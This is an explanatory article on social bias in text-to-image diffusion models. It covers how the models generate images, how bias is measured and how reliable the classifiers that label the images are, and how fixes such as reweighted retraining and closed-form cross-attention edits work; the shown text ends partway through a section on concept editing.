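# Reducing social bias in text-to-image diffusion models by changing their internal parts, and revising the fixes when definitions of bias change

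## How does a text-to-image model work, and where can bias enter?

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most of the models that researchers can download and inspect are diffusion models, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' FLUX. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until an image appears. A prompt never specifies everything in the image. "A photo of a doctor" leaves out the doctor's gender, age and skin colour, as well as the room and the lighting, so the model has to fill these in.

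Social bias is a systematic skew in how the generated images show groups of people. When Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 the prompt "A portrait photo of a firefighter", all nine images showed white men. A trait such as gender is called an attribute, and the values a study allows it to take are its categories. Whether a skew is wrong depends on what share of the images one thinks each group should have, but the mechanism that produces the skew doesn't depend on that judgment.

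### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, is still a common test bed for research on bias. Given the prompt "a photo of a doctor", the software first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words. Here each of the five words is one token. The software then adds start and end markers and pads the sequence to 77 tokens. A text encoder turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. This encoder is one half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to place matching images and texts close together in a shared vector space. The 77 vectors together form the prompt embedding, which is the only information about the prompt that reaches the rest of the system.

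The picture begins as noise in a compressed space rather than as noisy pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) moved the process into this space in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce computation. They first trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder that shrinks an image and a decoder that restores it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a latent, a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers at each. To generate an image, the program fills such a grid with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. A "seed" fixes the draw so that anyone can repeat it.

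The diffusion backbone now receives the noisy latent, the number of the current step and the prompt embedding, and predicts the noise in the latent. The program removes part of the predicted noise and runs the backbone again on the result, usually a few dozen times. Training sets the same task with the answer known. The developers take the latent of a real captioned image, mix in noise ε, and adjust the backbone to make the average squared error small:

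loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, prompt)‖²

Here zₜ is the noisy latent at step t and ε_θ is the backbone's prediction. The backbone lowers its error by learning which pictures go with which captions, including who tends to appear in them, even though the formula has no term for people or groups. After the last step, the decoder turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass.

### How the words reach the image

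The backbone of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent to a coarse grid and then enlarges it again. Attention layers sit at several resolutions along the way, and *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes them as coming in pairs, a self-attention layer followed by a cross-attention layer. Both compute the same thing:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

In cross-attention, each position in the image supplies a query (a row of Q), and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value (rows of K and V). The layer multiplies the query with every key to get a score for each token, divides the scores by the square root of the vector length d, and uses the softmax function to turn them into weights that add up to one. The image position then receives the weighted average of the values. At a position where a face is forming, the token "doctor" may get much of the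 weight, and its value vector may then contribute features such as a white coat, and perhaps an association with men.

These weights can be drawn as a map for each word. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows such maps for Google's model Imagen, where "bear" and "bird" have high weights in different regions of the same picture. The matrices that turn prompt vectors into keys and values act only on text but belong to the backbone, so later repairs can edit them to change what "doctor" contributes without altering the text encoder.

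In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the image. This lets the model keep distant parts of the picture consistent, such as the hands and the face.

### Guidance

A backbone run as described so far follows its prompt rather loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition with an empty one at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At generation the program makes both predictions at every step and extrapolates from one through the other:

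guided prediction = ε(∅) + w · [ε(prompt) − ε(∅)]

Here ∅ is the empty prompt and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction; Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses w = 7.5 by default. (Ho and Salimans weight the two predictions by (1 + w) and −w, so their w is smaller by one.) Higher guidance makes images fit the prompt better but vary less.

Less variety can also mean a different mix of people. According to *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), guidance ideally samples images in proportion to p(image) · p(prompt | image)ʷ, where w is the guidance scale. Suppose the empty prompt gave men and women equally often, and an image of a man counted as twice as good a match for "doctor" as an image of a woman. Men would make up two thirds of the images at w = 1 and eight ninths at w =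 3.

Real models depart from this ideal, but their outputs still drift as guidance changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, used FLUX.2 to generate faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales from 1 to 5. For the average occupation, the share of women varied by 15.9 percentage points between scales. Guidance strengthened the real-world majority in 96.2% of test cases for mostly male occupations, but in only 39.6% for mostly female ones. They argue that this difference arises because FLUX.2's empty-prompt prediction leans towards women, so subtracting it, as the guidance formula does, pushes the result towards men. When they shifted the empty prompt towards "male", the difference shrank, which supports their explanation.

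### What changed with diffusion transformers

Newer models have replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), cuts the latent into patches of 2 by 2 positions and treats each patch as a token, so an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels becomes 4,096 tokens. The model joins these with the text tokens in one sequence, and attention connects every token to every other. This combines self-attention and cross-attention in one operation, although text and image keep separate weights. In a U-Net, the prompt embedding stays the same at every layer, whereas here the forming image changes the text vectors as they pass through the layers.

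According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), the first blocks of FLUX.1 use separate weights for text and image, and the next 38 use shared weights for both. After the last block, the model discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens.

The prompt can also enter a model through more than one channel. Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, two from the CLIP family and the much larger language model T5-XXL (*oboro*, 2025). FLUX.1 receives a vector for each token and a single pooled vector for the whole prompt. The pooled vector is combined with the step number to adjust the computation inside the blocks (*SHIFT*, 2026). Correcting only the token vectors therefore leaves the pooled vector unchanged.

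Both models are also trained differently, using rectified flow. This method mixes image and noise along a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t)·x + t·ε, and trains the network to predict the direction of that line, ε − x, instead of the noise. The models still generate images in a sequence of small steps, and guidance still applies. For repairs, the change of architecture matters more than the change in training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAIRFLOW* that many methods for reducing bias rely on the U-Net's separate cross-attention layers or its narrow middle, and a diffusion transformer has neither.

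### Generation as a mixture

All of this machinery can be summed up in one line, which Sakurai and Sato use as their starting point. Let z be an attribute that the prompt leaves open, such as the doctor's gender. Then

p(image | prompt) = Σ_z p(image | z, prompt) · p(z | prompt)

The sum runs over the categories of z. The first factor describes what the images look like within each category, and the second, p(z | prompt), is how often each category appears. If a model draws 80 men and 20 women for every 100 doctors, its p(z | prompt) is 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. A fix tries to replace these numbers with a chosen target distribution, such as 0.5 and 0.5.

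In a sampler that adds no further randomness, the prompt and seed together determine the image, so 0.8 is the share of seeds that produce a man. No part of the model stores this number. A fix has to make some of those seeds produce a woman instead, and should ideally change little else. *Debias Anything* (2026) shows an example with six seeds, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "A face of a doctor". The method changes the gender in two of the six images but keeps the clothing, pose, background and expression. Six seeds can only illustrate what it means to change the second factor and keep the first.

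Sakurai and Sato replace p(z | prompt) directly. They draw a category from a distribution of their choice, append it to the prompt (say, "gender: female") and generate the image. Their derivation assumes that the category is independent of the image once the prompt is known, which can't be true of a finished picture where the category is visible. But the procedure doesn't need this assumption, because drawing one category and keeping it for the whole generation is exactly how one samples from a mixture. Averaging the predictions for "male doctor" and "female doctor" at every step with fixed weights would not sample from that mixture, and would tend to produce faces that could pass for either gender.

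Generating equal numbers of men and women does not constrain the formula's first factor, so the women might all be young and the men all grey-haired. z can stand for gender and age together, but then somebody has to choose a target for every combination.

### Where a skew can enter

The training data are the obvious source of bias. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web images. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. For a long list of social categories, such as "sailor" or "client", they then compared the share of women in these images with the share in pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A linear fit accounted for 64% of the variation across categories for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4.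 This is a strong correlation, but it doesn't prove that the data caused the bias. The evidence is also indirect, because these two 2022 models were trained on subsets of a larger sister collection. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis for Stable Diffusion 3 because Stability AI has not disclosed its training data.

The text encoder can add bias of its own because its developers trained it separately, on other data. *LightFair* (2025) found that, in the CLIP space, the embedding of "CEO" was closer to the average image of a man and that of "Nurse" to the average image of a woman. Across 80 occupations, those with a larger gap between the two distances tended to have a more uneven gender balance in their generated images.

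The backbone can increase a skew already present in its input. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, argue that it tends to generate the most probable kind of person for a prompt, which exaggerates the proportions in its training data. *LightFair* reports a larger gender gap among generated images than among the prompt embeddings behind them, for six occupations. Distances between texts and distances between images may not be on the same scale, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

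Image compression is the least certain entry point for bias. Smith and colleagues reason that an autoencoder keeps the features common in its training data and may lose details of skin tone or facial structure in underrepresented groups, but they don't measure this. The closest evidence comes from neural networks built to compress photographs of faces, which are a different technology. *Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them and found that at low bitrates African faces came out with lighter skin, while other groups changed less. Those networks used between 0.01 and 0.70 bits per pixel. At 16 bits per number, the latent of Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses one bit per pixel, and the 16-channel latents of Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use four. Any effect in these models would therefore probably be milder. It would also mainly change how a group looks, which is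 the first factor of the mixture, and have less effect on how often the group appears.

### Where fixes are applied

Sakurai and Sato rewrite the prompt, which leaves every part of the model unchanged. The methods that change a part of the model work in four places.

- At the diffusion backbone, developers retrain or edit the weights, or they steer the network's internal signals while it generates.
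- At the text encoder, they adjust the network that produces the vectors, as *LightFair* does by training a small add-on until an occupation lies equally far from the images of each category.
- At the prompt embedding, they leave both networks as they are and change the vectors for one particular prompt, which Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, do in the course of denoising.
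- At an image representation, such as the vector that CLIP computes from a picture, they add a learned vector, the additive residual, to cancel the information about an attribute.

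## What counts as bias in generated images, and how is it measured?

Judging whether a fix works requires a definition of bias. The definition has four parts: the attributes that matter, the categories each attribute can take, the target share of images for each category, and the prompts to which the target applies.

### Three notions of fairness

Smith and colleagues sort the targets in use into three families. Demographic parity means that groups appear in equal shares, such as half women and half men, regardless of their real-world shares. Proportional representation means that the shares match an outside statistic, such as a census or national labour figures. Performance parity means that the images look as good, and follow the prompt as closely, for one group as for another.

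Demographic parity and proportional representation can require opposite corrections. Suppose a model generates 100 images of nurses, and 70 of them show women. Under demographic parity, that is 20 women too many. But 87% of registered nurses in the United States were women in 2023, so under proportional representation it is 17 too few.

Using outside statistics also involves choices. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) wanted a reference figure for "cleaner", but in the US data women make up about 29% of janitors and about 89% of maids and housekeepers. They used a weighted average of 46%. Such figures apply to one country in one year, and both the figures and their categories change over time.

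Naming a target doesn't settle how close the results must come to it. Smith and colleagues use "target fairness" for studies that state an ideal and measure the distance to it, and "threshold fairness" for those that also set a tolerance and a rule for passing. Most of the papers they reviewed set no threshold. They accept this in exploratory work, but argue that anyone who claims to have achieved fairness needs one, because otherwise any reduction in a gap can be called a success. A tolerance can be hard to meet. In a 2023 audit they cite, only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of US workforce figures.

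They also found that precise targets are "largely undefended". Papers use a 50/50 split or the makeup of the current workforce as the target without explaining why that share would be fair. Choosing either target is a value judgment, and a model can meet it while still serving a group badly.

### From a prompt to a number

Gupta and Brown measured gender bias in a typical way. They chose 20 occupations and wrote five gender-neutral prompts for each, such as "a photo of a surgeon". Each of four versions of Stable Diffusion generated 20 images per prompt, or 100 per occupation. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, labelled every image "man" or "woman". Gupta and Brown then compared the shares of men and women with 50% and with US labour statistics.

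Other studies use different labelling tools. FairFace is a classifier trained on a racially balanced set of face photographs. CLIP can label images without special training, by checking whether an image lies closer to "a photo of a man" or "a photo of a woman" in its vector space. A vision-language model can label an image by answering a question about it in text. Some pipelines first run a face detector to discard images with no usable face.

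The shares then have to become a single number. A common choice is the parity distance:

parity distance = √ Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Here pₖ is the measured share of category k and qₖ is its target share. For 80% men and 20% women against a 50/50 target, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42. Zero is a perfect match, and a model that generates only men scores 0.71. *FairGen* (2024) and *Balancing Act* (2024) both use this measure under the name Fairness Discrepancy. They average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels, so a set of androgynous faces, each rated half man and half woman, would score zero against the 50/50 target.

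The parity distance also doesn't show which group is over-represented. Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, tested DeCoDi, a method that pushes a model away from a description of the over-represented group. In generated images of nurses, the share of women fell from 99.5% to 13%. By the formula, the distance improved from 0.70 to 0.52, even though men were now over-represented.

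Bias scores from different papers are often not comparable, because the papers use different formulas. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) reports the deviation of one share from its target, so the 80/20 split that gives a parity distance of 0.42 scores 0.3. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts one share from the other, which gives 0.6 for the same split.

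Any such number carries sampling error. With n images and a true share p, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and 100 images, this margin is 9.8 percentage points either way, so a perfectly balanced model would often produce 43 or 58 women in 100 images. Its parity distance would average about 0.06 instead of zero, because the distance can't be negative. Generating 1,000 images per prompt, as Gaintseva and colleagues did, cuts the margin to 3.1 points. A margin of 5 points requires about 385 images, so a study with 100 can't reliably apply a 5-point pass mark.

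Small samples can also produce apparent patterns by chance. Gupta and Brown report that the share of men varied with the wording of the prompt, with an average standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But each wording had only 20 images, and at that size chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 11 points, so much of the reported variation may be noise.

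There is better evidence that prompt wording matters. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) collected about 2,000 Stable Diffusion faces for near-synonyms such as "a person" and "an individual", had people label them, and found markedly different gender balances. *HoloFair* (2026) tested eight models and reports that outputs can look fair by default but become skewed when the prompt adds a trait such as competence. A definition of bias is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prompts.

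### How far the labels can be trusted

Classifiers label gender from faces, which don't reveal anyone's gender identity. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) points out that "gender" in this literature can only mean perceived gender presentation. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) describes its results as shares of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces, since the images depict no real person. Perceived gender is arguably the right thing to measure, because viewers also have only the picture to go on. However, of the 36 papers the survey reviewed, 6 looked beyond two genders. Binary labels leave non-binary people out of both the measured shares and the shares a fix aims for.

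The labels can also be wrong. Lyu and colleagues had two people label 6,000 images from three models and compared the results with seven automatic detectors. In 12.48% of the images, the annotators couldn't assign a gender because the picture showed no person, several people or no clear face. CLIP assigned a gender to all of these images. FairFace, which looks for a face first, rejected about 72% of them. The least accurate detector was a variant of CLIP that discards images when its confidence is low. It also discarded 81% of the usable images, and it overestimated one model's bias by 27%.

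Errors on clear images don't cancel out either. FairFace labelled 98.7% of the men correctly but only 88.3% of the women. Teo and colleagues give the formula for what follows. If p is the true share of men, and a_m and a_w are the classifier's accuracies for men and women, then

measured share of men = p · a_m + (1 − p) · (1 − a_w)

With these accuracies, a balanced model would appear to draw 55% men. A developer who adjusted a fix until FairFace classified half the people as men would end up with a model that draws about 44% men.

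Teo and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the gender share of faces generated by StyleGAN2, an older model. Even with about 97% accuracy, the classifier gave an estimate that was off by 4.98% of the true value. Three earlier papers had reported improvements of between 0.32% and 2.35%, all smaller than this error. When Teo and colleagues used the classifier's known accuracies to correct the estimate, the error fell to 0.62%.

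Classifier error may also affect Gupta and Brown's results. They report that 35% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's nurses were men, whereas Gaintseva and colleagues, using CLIP, counted 0.7% among 1,000 images from the same model. Only one of Gupta and Brown's five prompts matched the one Gaintseva and colleagues used. The other four may explain part of the gap, but Gupta and Brown's classifier, DeepFace, may also have mislabeled many women as men. A reviewer who checked 50 of their images by hand found only two wrong labels, but that sample is too small to settle the question. Gupta and Brown's most striking result, that 57.6% of images for traditionally female occupations show men, therefore needs confirmation with another classifier.

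Race is harder to label than gender. Gaintseva and colleagues compared CLIP's labels with those of GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI. The two agreed on gender in at least 98% of images, but on race in only 60% of images from SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, and 46% from the newer model SANA. Of the people GPT-4o labelled white, CLIP labelled 26% white in the SDXL images and 5% in the SANA images, and routinely labelled the others Latino or Asian. Two human annotators mostly sided with GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other on race only about 80% of the time. The measured effect of the researchers' debiasing method also depended on which model did the labelling. On SDXL, the method reduced the racial gap by 35% using CLIP's labels and by 65% using GPT-4o's.

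By contrast, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95% accuracy on race for CLIP. That test used only four racial categories and left out Latino and Middle Eastern people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups. It took the race named in the prompt as the true label, which assumes that the image matched the prompt. Naming a race in the prompt probably also makes the faces easier to classify. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the categories and kind of images used in the test.

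Human raters are the usual standard, but they disagree too. Kupssinskü and colleagues had two people and GPT-4o label 1,200 images from SDXL, half of them generated with DeCoDi. The table shows how often each pair of raters chose the same label.

| Images and attribute | GPT-4o and rater 1 | GPT-4o and rater 2 | Rater 1 and rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, gender: original | 100% | 99% | 99% |
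| Nurses, gender: with DeCoDi | 96% | 90% | 92% |
| Firefighters, race: original | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Firefighters, race: with DeCoDi | 63% | 59% | 74% |
| CEOs, age: original | 24% | 67% | 50% |
| CEOs, age: with DeCoDi | 80% | 95% | 83% |

Kupssinskü and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o can be a viable substitute for human raters. Their results for gender support this. For race, agreement drops on the images that must be judged to test a fix, possibly because the method mixes the features of several groups in one face. For age, the human raters agreed on only half of the original images of CEOs, so their labels provide little basis for judging GPT-4o.

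Using CLIP to measure bias raises a further problem when the image model is itself built on CLIP. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, uses a text encoder from the same CLIP version that many studies use as their classifier. If a fix moves a prompt within CLIP's vector space and CLIP then labels the result, a flaw in that space can affect both steps and go unnoticed. The remedy is to check the results with a second classifier. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) trains a model on CLIP's labels and repeats the main measurements with FairFace and a vision-language model. The classifiers agreed more often after training than before, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to exploit CLIP's mistakes.

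### Do the images stay good?

A fix could reach perfect parity and still ruin the pictures, so most studies also report image quality and prompt-following. The standard measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses an image-recognition network called Inception to turn a set of generated images and a set of reference images into vectors, and compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets:

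FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of reference photographs, so a lower score is better. If the reference photographs show mostly men, a model's FID can get worse when it starts to generate more women, even if every image is flawless. *Balancing Act* therefore uses a reference set with balanced attributes.

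CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, with negative values set to zero and the result rescaled. Gaintseva and colleagues report a score of 26.4 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 before their fix and 26.6 after it, averaged over 30,000 images generated from everyday captions. This is good evidence that the fix preserves how well images match ordinary prompts, but weaker evidence that it does so for portraits of doctors and CEOs.

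CLIPScore also inherits CLIP's association of "CEO" with men, so a good picture of a female CEO may get a lower score than an equally good picture of a male one. *LightFair* nevertheless defines performance parity as an equal CLIPScore for every category. The encoder it debiases is CLIP, which also provides the training signal and is used to measure image quality.

### What the benchmarks of 2026 find

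A benchmark tests every model with the same prompts, labelling method and scoring so that the results can be compared. For the *BiasIG* benchmark, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 47,040 prompts covering 179 occupations, 12 pairs of opposite characteristics such as "rich" and "poor", and 11 kinds of social relation. To label the generated images, they fine-tuned a vision-language model on the FairFace photographs. On 1,000 generated images labelled by ten annotators, this model averaged 97.9% accuracy across sex, race and age, compared with 65.5% for CLIP. The team kept sex binary because they saw no reliable way to infer a non-binary gender from appearance.

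The eight models tested date from 2022 to 2024, so the results are dated. Most models were fairly balanced by sex but not by race or age. For "an attractive person", every SDXL image showed someone young, and 95% showed someone white. Naming one attribute in a prompt could also change the balance of another. With SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, 51% of the images of a "tennis player" showed women, but only 22% did when the prompt added "South Asian". A fix that balances race by adding such words could therefore unbalance gender.

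For prompts that don't specify the attributes, the models scored between 82 and 89 out of 100. A model can score this high and still be heavily biased, because the formula takes the cosine similarity between the measured and target shares, adds one and halves the result. A model that generated only men would score 85 against a 50/50 target, and one with an 80/20 split would score 93.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explicit request can overcome the stereotyped defaults of newer models. It turns stereotypes from two existing collections into 1,831 scenes with three prompts each. One prompt leaves the attribute open ("a mover helping with relocation"), one names the stereotypical attribute ("a man mover") and one names its opposite ("a woman mover"). Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025, generated three images per prompt, and a vision-language model judged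 which attribute each image showed.

When prompts did not specify the attribute, 52% of the images showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. In scenes where all three images from these prompts showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time. Requests for the opposite succeeded only 54% of the time, and nearly a third of the resulting images showed the stereotype. When asked for a woman mover, Qwen-Image generated a man in every sampled image.

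Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept those where Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so the 52% is not a general rate of stereotyping. The judge also came from the same Qwen family as the image model. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the shares were lower but the contrast was similar, at 37% against 3.5%. The gap between the two kinds of request also appeared on Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to select the scenes. On that model, the gap reached 59 points in the scenes with the strongest defaults.

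They also ran the open-ended prompts on two commercial models and rated how strongly each image showed the stereotype, on a scale from 0 to 5. Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 3.2, Qwen-Image 3.4, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 3.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2 3.2, although Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21% of requests. GPT Image 2 had the highest stereotype score even though 99.6% of its images matched their prompts, compared with 78% for Stable Diffusion 3. Better prompt-following evidently does little to reduce stereotyping in attributes that the prompt doesn't specify.

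## What happens when the diffusion backbone is retrained or edited?

A backbone's training loss is an average over captioned images, so retraining can correct a skew by changing how much each image counts. Editing is much faster and computes new values for only a small share of the trained weights.

### Retraining with a small reference set

Suppose a collection of portraits contains 80% women and 20% men, and the target is half and half. If every picture of a man counted 2.5 times (0.5 / 0.2) and every picture of a woman 0.625 times (0.5 / 0.8), the weighted collection would be balanced. This technique, called importance reweighting, is easy when every picture is labelled. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where the pictures are unlabelled. The developer has a large biased collection and a small reference set whose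 makeup matches the target, and knows only which of the two each picture comes from.

The weights then come from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two sets apart. If it sees equally many pictures from both sets and gives picture x a probability d(x) of coming from the reference set, the weight is

w(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x)) ≈ p_reference(x) / p_biased(x)

This quotient is a density ratio, which earlier work used to reweight the training data of GANs, an older kind of image generator. But a discriminator with few reference pictures becomes overconfident. In one test with a biased collection of 40,000 mostly female faces and 5,000 reference faces, more than 75% of the biased collection received a weight below 0.01, so training with these weights would ignore most of the data. The correct weight for a typical female face was about 0.625.

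Kim and colleagues let the ratio vary with the noise level instead. Diffusion training adds noise to every picture, which makes the two sets look more alike, so the discriminator's estimates become less extreme and more accurate. In a two-dimensional test where the true ratio was known, the total error was 39.1% of the error with fixed weights.

A weight that depends on the noisy picture no longer fits the ordinary loss, so they add a correction. Leaving out a factor that balances the noise levels, the new loss is

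average of w_t(x_t) · ‖s_θ(x_t, t) − ∇log p(x_t | x₀) − ∇log w_t(x_t)‖²

Here x₀ is the clean picture and x_t its noisy version at level t. The network's prediction s_θ is a direction towards more probable pictures, equivalent to a noise prediction with a different sign and scale. The second term is the correct answer in ordinary training. The third term points towards pictures that are more typical of the reference set. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the ratio is exact, this loss has the same minimum as training on the target distribution. The third term also produces most of the improvement in practice. On small pictures of animals and vehicles, with a reference set 5% as large as the biased one, the weights alone slightly worsened the FID, from 12.99 to 13.27. The third term alone lowered it to 11.62, and both together lowered it to 11.51.

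The main experiments used models that take no prompt. Two of the four datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, mostly of animals and objects, and were skewed between those classes. FFHQ contains photographs of faces, which the team sampled so that 80% or 90% showed women. With 80% women and only 500 reference photographs, the method improved FID slightly, from 7.29 with ordinary training on all the pictures to 7.10. With 90% women and 5,000 reference photographs, the improvement was larger, from 5.75 to 4.83.

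The results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, are also given as shares. The target was 25% for each of four groups, and the reference set held about 8,100 photographs.

| | Training photographs | Ordinary training | Reweighted training | Reference set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hair not black | 46.5% | 42.8% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Men, hair not black | 29.6% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 29.8% |
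| Women, black hair | 11.5% | 13.0% | 20.1% | 19.3% |
| Men, black hair | 12.4% | 14.2% | 21.1% | 22.9% |
| Parity distance | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| FID | – | 3.55 | 2.40 | 2.82 |

Reweighting removed most of the skew, but training on the reference set alone balanced the groups just as well. Adding the large biased collection improved only image quality.

The only test of the loss on a text-to-image model is in an appendix. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the prompt "nurse" with about 50 reference images. The sample images from before fine-tuning show only women, while those from after include a male nurse. Kim and colleagues don't report the proportions of women and men, so the test shows that the loss can be applied to such a model but not how much gender skew would remain.

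The reference set also fixes the target for every attribute, including those that nobody listed. As a shortcut, Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 500 pictures of men and 500 of women, then compared them with the balanced face photographs. The generated pictures had an FID of 95.63, compared with 21.87 for a model trained on 5,000 real reference photographs. They attribute the gap to the uncontrolled age and race of the generated people, though differences in framing and style could explain as much of it. Either way, balancing one attribute is not enough to make a good reference set, and a new target requires new pictures and another round of training.

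### Rewriting what a word contributes

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) showed that a developer can change what a model assumes about a word without further training. The method, TIME, edits the matrices that turn prompt vectors into keys and values in cross-attention. These matrices make up 2.2% of the parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the edit takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

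TIME needs a source prompt, such as "a CEO", and a destination prompt, such as "a female CEO". The text encoder gives "CEO" a different vector in each, because a token's vector also reflects the words before it. Let c be the vector in the source prompt and c* the vector in the destination prompt. The value that the layer computes for the destination is v = Wc*. TIME looks for a new matrix W′ that sends c close to v but stays close to W:

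minimise Σ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The sum runs over the tokens of the source prompt, and λ sets the penalty for changing the matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

W′ = (λW + Σ vᵢcᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

This is a closed-form edit. The same formula with keys in place of values gives the new key matrix.

A case with two dimensions instead of 768 shows what the edit does. Let W be the identity matrix, c = (1, 0), v = (1, 0.5) and λ = 0.1. With semicolons between rows,

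W′ = [1.1, 0; 0.5, 0.1] · [1.1, 0; 0, 0.1]⁻¹ = [1, 0; 0.45, 1]

The new matrix sends c to about (1, 0.45), close to its destination. But it also acts on every other word. A similar word at (0.8, 0.6), which nobody wanted to change, moves to about (0.8, 0.96). A word at (0, 1), which has nothing in common with c, stays where it is. For a single edited vector, the general rule is

W′x = Wx + (v − Wc) · (c·x) / (λ + c·c)

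Every other vector x therefore shifts along the same line as the edited word, in proportion to its overlap c·x. If "developer" and "CEO" have similar vectors, an edit that produces more female developers will probably produce more female CEOs too.

Orgad and colleagues observed this spill-over from "developer" to "CEO", and found that occupations with the same stereotypical gender affected each other more strongly. To measure spill-over in general, they made 104 edits, mostly unrelated to social bias, such as turning "a dog" into "a green dog". Related prompts such as "a puppy" followed the edit in 69% of images, as intended. For neighbouring prompts that should have stayed the same, such as "a cat", the share of correct images fell from 90% to 68% after single edits, and to 47% after 82 edits at once. FID and CLIPScore on everyday captions hardly changed after single edits (12.67 to 12.10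 and 31.24 to 30.88), so standard quality measures can miss this kind of damage.

Reducing gender bias takes an extra step, because a full edit towards "a female CEO" would make most CEOs women. For each of 35 occupations, the team searched for the λ at which a prompt such as "A photo of a CEO" produced about as many women as men. These values ranged from 0.01 for "housekeeper" to 1,000,000 for "clerk". The team then tested each edited model on five other prompts, such as "A CEO laughing", using CLIP as the classifier. Their bias score is how far the share of women is from 50%, divided by 50%, so parity scores 0 and a single gender scores 1.

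The average score fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Each score is calculated from 40 images, so even a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.13 by chance. Randomly adding "male" or "female" to the prompt, which should give near parity, scored 0.14.

The results for single occupations were uneven. The share of women rose from 2% to 50% among farmers and from 4% to 35% among CEOs. Among teachers it fell from 85% to 35%, so the images went from mostly women to mostly men, and nurses were still 92% women. A single edit for all the occupations, with one λ, brought the average down only to 0.48. The edited models still mostly followed explicit requests for a gender. After edits towards men, prompts for "a female" member of the occupation still produced women in 99.7% of images. After edits towards women, prompts for men produced men in 88% of images, down from 94%.

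### Protecting other words

TIME's penalty on changing the matrix treats all directions alike. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced it with a list of concepts whose outputs should stay the same. Their method, UCE, minimises

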